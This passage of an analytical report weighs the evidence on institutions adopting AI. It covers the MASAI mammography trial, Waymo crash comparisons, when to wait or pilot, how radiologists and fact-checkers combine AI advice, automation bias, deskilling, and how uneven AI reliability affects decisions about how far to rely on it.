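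These results don't necessarily contradict the New York simulation. The Wisconsin tool, which adds up points for nine facts about the defendant, is much simpler than Kleinberg's model, and the judge was free to ignore it. A simulation can only show what a court would gain if it followed the model. Judges elsewhere did respond to recommendations. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without explicit recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. A court deciding whether to adopt a tool therefore needs to test it with its own judges.

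### Breast screening with and without AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden gives a cleaner estimate because it randomly assigned patients, not just advice. In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

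Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are often more aggressive than the cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
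|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. On these figures, a programme that screens 100,000 women without AI would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening and use far more of its radiologists' time.

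Finding fewer cancers is harmful only if finding the missed ones would have helped. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment she doesn't need. The higher share of cancers found at screening doesn't show that the extra detections helped, because the share would have risen from 74 to 78 percent even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and there had still been 93 interval cancers.

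Interval cancer rates are a better test, but they differed little between the groups. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and the result met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent, which the trial did not establish.

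*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but a small invasive cancer might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

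The saving in radiologists' time is the most secure result, but its size depends partly on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. A country that already uses only one has less work to save. MASAI also tested only one AI system, on one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

The trial shows what a clinic gives up by refusing AI support. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what a clinic gives up by keeping radiologists involved. Gommers says the results don't support replacing them. The value of that human check depends on how people behave when they see AI advice.

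### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Self-driving cars raise the question of how good a system should be before anyone may use it. *The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research organisation RAND, models American road deaths under different dates of introduction. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the report's scenarios. In the first, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070.

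Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and an early start saved more lives over the long term in all of them. That sounds conclusive, but the scenarios share some assumptions, especially that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran the robotics company Nuro, and said that he had no influence on the report.)

Neither of RAND's two scenarios happened. Consumers could not buy driverless cars in 2020, but Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, began offering driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix that year, then expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. It kept its driverless cars off freeways at first. Its safety record therefore comes from a restricted rollout, which falls between the two scenarios.

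Waymo's safety record is good so far. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the newest peer-reviewed study of the company's crash rates, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and did not do significantly worse in any of 11 crash types. Waymo conducted the study itself, so independent checks matter.

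*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

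Waymo's mix of cities doesn't explain the difference, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives an advantage of about 67 percent. The advantage ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, and Waymo drove too little in Austin to estimate it there. Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to the newest human-driven cars, which have modern safety features.

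The comparison still has weaknesses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. The cars may drive more on slow streets, where crashes are rarer or milder, and nobody has published mileage by speed limit. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark if Waymo's passengers would otherwise have ridden with an average driver, but too lenient if they would have taken a bus or a taxi with a sober driver.

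Injury comparisons need a further correction because an empty car has no one to injure. Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of the Waymo cars in their reportable crashes had no passengers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering several companies, Jang (2026) found that someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Passengers shouldn't count empty cars as a safety benefit, but a city reasonably can, unless those cars add to traffic.

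There isn't yet enough data to conclude much about deaths. Human drivers in the study areas had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo had none, but an equally dangerous fleet would average about 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The company now claims 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 220 million miles, according to the trade newsletter EVwire, but that is its own figure and combines deaths with serious injuries.

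A city that keeps Waymo off streets like those in the studies is probably accepting more crashes. The evidence doesn't extend to other companies' driverless cars, because those companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. One of them, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

RAND's estimate was less accurate as a forecast. It assumed that self-driving cars would enter wide use when barely safer than people, but Waymo's were already far safer on most measures while its fleet was still small. This weakens the argument that the public must accept mediocre cars so that they can improve, but doesn't refute it, since companies can improve their cars by driving even a small fleet on public roads. Kalra also warned that moving too fast could lead to a crash and a backlash that halted the whole industry. She thought the right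 time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between barely better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

### When is it worth waiting?

An institution that delays using an AI gives up the benefits the AI would have brought in the meantime, but it may also learn whether the AI is dangerous. How much it learns depends on where the information comes from.

Suppose a hospital group can use an AI system for ten years. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is sound and saves 1 million dollars a year, and a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and loses 8 million a year. If the group had to commit for all ten years, it should refuse, because the expected loss is 800,000 dollars a year.

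If other hospitals will find out within a year whether the fault exists, the group can wait and adopt the system only if it is sound. It gives up one year of possible savings and expects to gain 7.2 million dollars over the other nine. But if only its own use will reveal the fault, the group learns nothing by waiting. It would do better to adopt straight away and stop after a year if the fault appears, for an expected gain of 6.4 million. A pilot at a tenth of the scale is better still, with an expected gain of 7.12 million, provided it is just as likely to expose the fault.

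If the pilot has only a 50 percent chance of revealing the fault, a clean result still leaves an 11 percent chance that the fault is there. The expected gain from expanding the system is then zero, so the money spent on the pilot was wasted. A hospital should therefore pilot the system on the cases most likely to expose a problem, even if easier cases would look better in a report.

Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about the danger over time, and that some industries may be unable to abandon the technology if it proves harmful. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as the danger looks less likely. If a more productive technology also does more damage when it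 goes wrong, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms adopt the technology too fast when other people bear part of the harm.

Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), assumes that people learn about harms from using the technology. This generally favours earlier adoption, because people discover problems sooner and regulators can respond to them. The case for adopting early is stronger when regulators can reverse the adoption.

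A small clinic can learn about a mammography system from a Swedish trial without using it, so it loses little by waiting for the results. But Waymo's crash rate on public roads could only be measured by driving on them. Some uses are also harder to reverse than others. A hospital can switch off a screening tool in an afternoon, but if it has stopped training radiologists, it may need years to train new ones.

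Even when a system is in use, people learn from it only if someone records the right data. Cruise's cars drove on public roads for years, but without full mileage figures, outsiders can't work out their crash rate. A ban can keep an institution from learning how an AI would have performed, just as jailing a defendant keeps a court from learning what they would have done if released. An insurer that bans an AI from a class of claims could still run it on those claims in the background and compare its answers with the outcomes. The insurer would then have some evidence of what it loses through the ban.

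## Does having a person review the AI keep both the safety and the gain?

Institutions that don't want to ban an AI system or let it decide alone often have a person review its output and make the final decision. This seems likely to work better than either the AI or the person alone, because the AI contributes its accuracy and the person catches its mistakes.

Having a person review the AI can sometimes keep both the safety and the gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system, working from unrelated evidence, each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. Taken by itself, a flag from either one means only a 6.5 percent chance that the patient is sick, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the same patient,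 the chance is 83 percent. The doctor could then justify a risky treatment that neither flag would justify by itself.

This works because the doctor has evidence that the AI lacks and combines it correctly with the AI's. If both had flagged an X-ray because of the same smudge, she would learn almost nothing new from the second flag, and a doctor who took it as confirmation would treat many healthy people.

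Advice can make people's decisions worse because they don't weigh evidence perfectly. Someone who did could give useless advice no weight. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to lose where the AI was more accurate.

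Those averages come from many different tasks and from AI systems that are now old, and they don't show what people were doing wrong. Later experiments offer an explanation because they measured more closely how people use advice.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether they also saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI, with history, and with both.

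The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition it looked for. It used only the image, so only the radiologists could take the clinical history into account.

Each radiologist worked under all four conditions. Some read the same X-rays with and without AI at least two weeks apart, so they would forget what the AI had predicted. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every assessment with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong.

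By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85. An ideal combination of a radiologist's own assessment with the AI's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments could have improved on the AI's alone.

Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent, but seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it and made the radiologists about 4 percent slower. A hospital that bought this AI to advise its radiologists would have paid for the AI and the extra time without significantly improving average accuracy.

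When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to them. But on average, gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out. The radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped them when they were unsure and hurt them when they were already confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

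Laziness is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists' readings were about as good as those of the doctors who originally diagnosed the patients, and paying some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Inexperience with the system is harder to rule out. The radiologists saw 50 example predictions before starting, far less practice than a year of using the software would give them.

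### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. To combine unrelated pieces of evidence, a person should multiply the odds by the strength of each piece, which is the same as adding logarithms. The model allows for people giving each source the wrong weight:

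log odds after seeing the AI = d × log odds from own reading + b × log strength of the AI's evidence

The weight a person gives the AI's evidence (b) and the weight they give their own reading (d) should both be 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that it is smaller. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

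Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30 percent. The AI, working from evidence she doesn't have, puts it at 2 percent. Combining the two correctly gives about 7 percent. If she gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, she ends up at 22 percent, which is better than 30 but still too high. Automation neglect on its own wastes some of the benefit of good advice, but it shouldn't make anyone's judgments worse than they would have been without the advice.

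The second mistake is treating the AI's opinion as new evidence when it partly repeats what the person has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, and other economists call a similar error correlation neglect.

Suppose the AI also puts the patient's chance of disease at 30 percent, because of the same shadow the radiologist noticed. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 30 percent. But 30 percent is three times the usual rate, so the AI's prediction looks like further evidence of disease. If she gives it full weight, she counts the shadow twice and arrives at 62 percent. If she gives it a quarter of full weight, she arrives at 38 percent.

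She may even move her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives 50 percent for patients with a shadow like this one, then 30 percent is mildly reassuring and her estimate should fall, but she raises it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's prediction misled radiologists about the direction in 22.5 percent of readings, and in those readings they did worse with AI. In another 52 percent, the prediction pointed in the right direction but seemed like stronger evidence than it was, and they did slightly worse. In the remaining quarter they did much better, which was just about enough to cancel the losses.

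Correcting one of these mistakes can make the other worse. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight, her first estimate would improve from 22 percent to the correct 7, but her second would worsen from 38 percent to 62. Encouraging staff to trust the AI is therefore not enough. They also need to know which evidence both they and the AI have used, which is hard to tell when the AI gives only a probability.

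### When the AI does better alone

In the model that Amin and colleagues use, a person and an AI each see some of the available evidence, and the person wrongly treats the AI's opinion as entirely new. The person therefore counts any shared evidence twice. How much this matters depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The AI's advice helps if its new evidence is worth more than the damage from double-counting.

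Suppose a doctor has 20 equally informative pieces of evidence about a patient and nothing else to go on, and two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. The table applies the model to three AI systems. It expresses accuracy as the number of separate pieces of evidence that would give an equally good estimate, so higher is better.

| | Weak AI | Medium AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence the AI has | 3 | 15 | 27 |
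| Pieces the doctor also has | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Doctor alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AI alone | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| Doctor with AI, counting shared evidence twice | 19.6 | 22.3 | 26.6 |
| Doctor with AI, combining correctly | 21 | 25 | 29 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, because it mostly repeats evidence she already has. The medium AI helps her. The strong AI does better without her. She has two pieces of evidence that it lacks, but she counts the other 18 twice, which hurts more than those two help.

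If the overlap is low, even a weak AI helps the doctor, until the AI improves enough to do better alone. If the overlap is very high, there may be no stage at which the doctor and AI do best together, so the best choice goes straight from the doctor alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually becomes the best choice in every case if the systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them.

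The result depends heavily on that "if". People may learn to discount advice that repeats what they know. The overlap can also change, for example if a hospital gives the AI a new kind of scan that the doctor never sees. The model also assumes that people give the AI's advice its full weight. The radiologists gave it much less, which protected them from some of the double-counting. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how advice can do harm than for estimating how often it does.

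The radiology data point in a similar direction, though. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to calculate who should assess it for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. A radiologist's time cost about 10 dollars a patient. If missing a case cost less than 100 dollars, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it cost much more, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, but in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would have been worthwhile far more often.

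### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

In selective automation, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared this with ordinary review in an online fact-checking experiment.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no web access. It gave each statement a probability, x, of being true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 80 percent of the statements with an x of 0.8 were true.

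They then defined V(x) as the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x is 0.9, for example, it would be right 90 percent of the time, and a person who sees that figure could match it by agreeing. If V(0.9) is lower than 0.9, people are making the decision worse, and the institution should leave such decisions to the AI.

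In the first stage of the experiment, about 1,500 people each checked 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability, x. People did better than the AI when it was uncertain. When x was 0.5, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI.

Knowing V(x) also lets an institution predict how well people would do under arrangements it hasn't tried. The prediction requires that a person's accuracy depend only on the probability they are shown, not on how the AI arrived at it or how the institution presents it. The researchers used the first-stage results to design five arrangements and predict their accuracy. In the second stage, they tested all five on new participants. The first row of the table shows the best arrangement according to V(x), and the third shows the best if people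 must make every decision.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
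| People, who see only a low, middle or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

If the AI had made every decision, it would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. People making every decision with its help were no more accurate and took 45 seconds per statement. But the AI's advice did make people more accurate than they were alone, by more than three percentage points, so an institution that must leave every decision to a person should still show that person the AI's probability.

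Selective automation was a little more accurate than either the AI or people with AI, and it more than halved the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference. V(x) is fairly flat there, meaning people do about as well when they see 0.4 as when they see 0.6. The AI's most useful predictions are the confident ones, and it has already decided those cases.

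More discussion between the people and the AI probably wouldn't have helped much. The researchers estimated that a statistical model using both the AI's probability and the person's would reach 75.3 percent, only 0.4 points above the best arrangement they tested.

People working without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. V(x) doesn't fully account for this shared difficulty, so it may be less reliable in fields where people and AI rely heavily on the same evidence.

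Unlike the radiologists, the participants gave the AI roughly the right weight, but they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks and methods.

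### What happens when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model when the fact-checking experiment was run in 2024. The latest version of the paper estimates how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2026. The researchers ran both models on 5,000 of the statements but reused their earlier measurements of V(x), so the new results are predictions and were not tested on people.

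| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was predicted to raise accuracy slightly compared with GPT-4o alone, but to lower it by 3.4 points compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. People are still more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on about one statement in seven, but by so little that leaving those statements to them adds only 0.3 points. An institution that adopted human review when its AI was mediocre may therefore find after a few upgrades that its reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

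The exact figures are uncertain. People might defer more to a model they knew was better, which would change V(x). Some of the AI's apparent errors also weren't errors. The researchers checked 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong according to the database, and 12 had incorrect or ambiguous labels.

High-stakes institutions have another reason for caution, because these percentages count every mistake equally. Under selective automation, nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident. Having people review those cases could still be worthwhile if they reliably stopped a few disasters.

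### When people follow wrong advice

People can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. The same doctor may be too sceptical one day and too trusting another.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) followed this change over a series of decisions. Doctors diagnosed each of 30 synthetic patients twice, first on their own and then after seeing a simulated AI's suggestion. After each patient, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors were right 74 percent of the time without help, and the AI was right 71 percent.

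The researchers looked at cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they switched to its answer in 26 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected the AI's answer in 68 percent of the cases where it was right, compared with 40 percent when trust was higher. So the same institutional rule for reviewing the AI can produce very different results, depending on how the AI performed on the last few cases.

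With only 20 doctors in each group, the percentages are imprecise. Trust also may not have caused the difference, since doctors might trust the AI most when they are least sure of themselves. The figures leave out cases where the doctor and the AI made the same mistake from the start. A reviewer couldn't catch those by comparing the AI's answer with their own, so the share of all AI errors that went uncorrected was probably higher.

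A randomised trial of physicians suggests that training doesn't solve the problem. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to judge its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the group whose advice was correct. The trial shows that many physicians failed to correct the wrong advice, but it had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the wrong advice left them worse off than having none.

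People can be even less critical when a chatbot gives them a complete answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments in which participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They could ask a chatbot secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

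Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them more likely to overrule the chatbot, though many still followed its mistakes. People solving puzzles online have less reason to be careful than a surgeon does, so the rates probably don't apply to hospitals. The form of the advice may matter more. CheXpert gave radiologists a number to weigh against their own reading, while a chatbot can do the reasoning for its users, leaving them with no judgment of their own to compare with its answer.

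A more accurate AI can also make people put in less effort. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. The effect on accuracy was small, but it may be larger elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people made better decisions with a less precise AI, because they stopped paying attention when it was more precise.

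### Do reviewers keep their skill?

Even a careful reviewer may get worse at the job over time, because someone who mostly checks an AI's answers gets less practice at finding their own. The reviewer would then catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, and would also make worse decisions when the institution has to rely on people because the AI has failed or gone offline.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had begun using software to point out possible growths. Doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced it and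 22.4 percent in the three months after.

If the software caused that drop, it is alarming, because these experienced doctors appear to have lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards. Detection may have fallen because the doctors were busier and therefore more tired or rushed.

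Another figure from the study supports the critics. After the clinics introduced the software, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which is also lower than the rate before, although randomised trials have generally found that such software helps doctors detect more adenomas. The doctors' skills may have declined by more than the software could make up for, but a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would explain both drops more simply. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unassisted performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

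Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and some of their skills seem to fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. A person reviewing an AI needs this kind of thinking to notice when something is wrong.

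Trainees failing to develop skills may be a bigger problem than experienced staff losing them. New radiologists learn partly by reading a great many ordinary scans. Under selective automation, the AI handles the cases that are easy for it, and those are probably the ones people learn from. A hospital that wants competent reviewers in ten years may have to give its trainees some of these cases to read without AI, even though this takes more time.

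### What makes review work

The reviewer needs evidence that the AI doesn't have, such as the clinical history the radiologists had, and enough time to use it. A reviewer who sees only the AI's answer and the data it used can still catch slips, but is more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes or count the same evidence twice.

It also helps to collect the reviewer's opinion before showing them the AI's. In the radiology experiment, the score of 0.88 came from a statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unassisted assessment with the AI's prediction, so nobody had to work out how much the two overlapped. A hospital could do the same with its own records. Radiologists who know about the formula might exaggerate to get their way, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave for future research. Forming an opinion first isn't enough by itself, since the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* did so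 and some still switched to wrong answers.

Reviewers do better when the institution directs their attention to where they can add the most. In the Swedish MASAI trial, where radiologists found more cancers with less work, only the high-risk mammograms got a second reading. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists received a prediction on every case. MASAI tested the extra attention together with the software's marks on suspicious areas, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

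Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether the AI could counteract swings in trust. When a person's trust was high, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance in those cases by 10 to 23 percent. When trust was low, it gave reasons supporting its answer, which reduced under-reliance in those cases by 13 to 31 percent. These ranges cover both doctors and laypeople. Making laypeople wait ten seconds before they could accept the AI's advice also helped when their trust was high. But showing doctors supporting explanations all the time made their diagnoses less accurate. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every case, because the researchers couldn't predict it well enough from behaviour. In most hospitals, doctors don't learn the right answer straight away, so their trust may change differently than it did in the study.

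The law may require a human reviewer whether or not one improves decisions, and the institution must then make the review work as well as it can. Where the institution can choose whether to have a reviewer, it should find out how many errors its reviewers catch. One way is to add cases with known mistakes, including rare, severe ones, to their ordinary work and remove them before they affect anyone. The test should also include enough correct cases to show how often reviewers wrongly overrule the AI. The institution should repeat the test whenever it upgrades the AI, because the new system may make different mistakes, and reviewers who improved the old system's decisions may make the new system's decisions worse.

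## How can reliance be matched to how reliable a system is in a given domain?

An institution gains most from an AI system by relying on it where it works and keeping people in charge elsewhere. That requires knowing how reliable the system is on the case at hand, but the institution usually has only an average score.

### Why an average score misleads

A language model can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a similar-looking one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyzes what this unevenness means for people deciding whether to use such a system.

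He compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI has learned to do well. Between them it has to guess from the tasks on either side, and the longer the span, the more the planks sag. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, an engineer would report an average span of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can't accept an average above 6 metres, they should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's figure is below their limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It is also why people who arrive at a bus stop at random times tend to wait longer than half the average gap between buses.

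In the full model, mastered tasks are scattered at random, with an average of λ of them per unit of task space. In a gap of length X, the AI's expected squared error averages X/6. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, so the average error a user meets is 1/(3λ), twice what the engineer's method would suggest. A perfect answer is worth 1 unit more to the user than doing without the AI, and errors reduce this by the squared error divided by q. The number q is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when the stakes are high. A user who relies on the AI for everything can therefore expect to gain

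1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq

This is worth doing only if R is at least 1. If the stakes double, q halves, and the AI needs twice the density of knowledge to be worth using blindly.

A user who can see how reliable the AI is on each task does better and gains something at any value of R, because they can use it only where the expected error is below q. When R is 0.5, relying on the AI for everything loses 1 unit per task, as much as a perfect answer would be worth. Gans's formulas imply that a user who could pick the right tasks would use the AI for about 35 percent of them and gain about 0.18 units per task overall. An institution that rejects this system because of its average performance is right that it can't use it everywhere, but gives up the gain from using it selectively.

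Better models don't remove the problem. Doubling the number of pylons cuts spans of 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4. The whole bridge is safer, but people still spend 80 percent of the walk on the long spans. It matters more where the developer puts the next pylon. Splitting an 8-metre span in half lowers the average length of the span under people's feet from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while splitting a 2-metre span lowers it only to 6.6. The engineer's average, which counts each span once, falls to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer judged on it has no reason to fix the worst gap.

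Gans's claim that users do worse than the average suggests depends on tasks being spread evenly across the whole space. Developers tend to collect the most data on common tasks, so an office with ordinary questions may do better than a benchmark predicts. The benchmark is still a poor guide, but its score can be too low as well as too high.

In Gans's model, caution can also perpetuate itself. Suppose staff see the AI's results only on the tasks they give it. If a new version becomes good at tasks they have learned to avoid, they won't find out or benefit until someone tries it on those tasks. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Learning is especially slow when tasks vary in many ways, and faster in a narrow workflow with fixed templates. As with a ban, an insurer can keep learning by running the AI in the background on claims that people decide. It should also retest the old uses, because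 a real upgrade may make the AI worse at some tasks, which Gans assumes never happens.

### Getting a confidence figure worth using

To match reliance to reliability, an institution first defines a class of cases and measures the AI's errors on it. It then obtains a calibrated confidence level for each answer, sets a confidence threshold, and sends cases that fall below it to people. It continues to measure the AI's errors while the system is in use.

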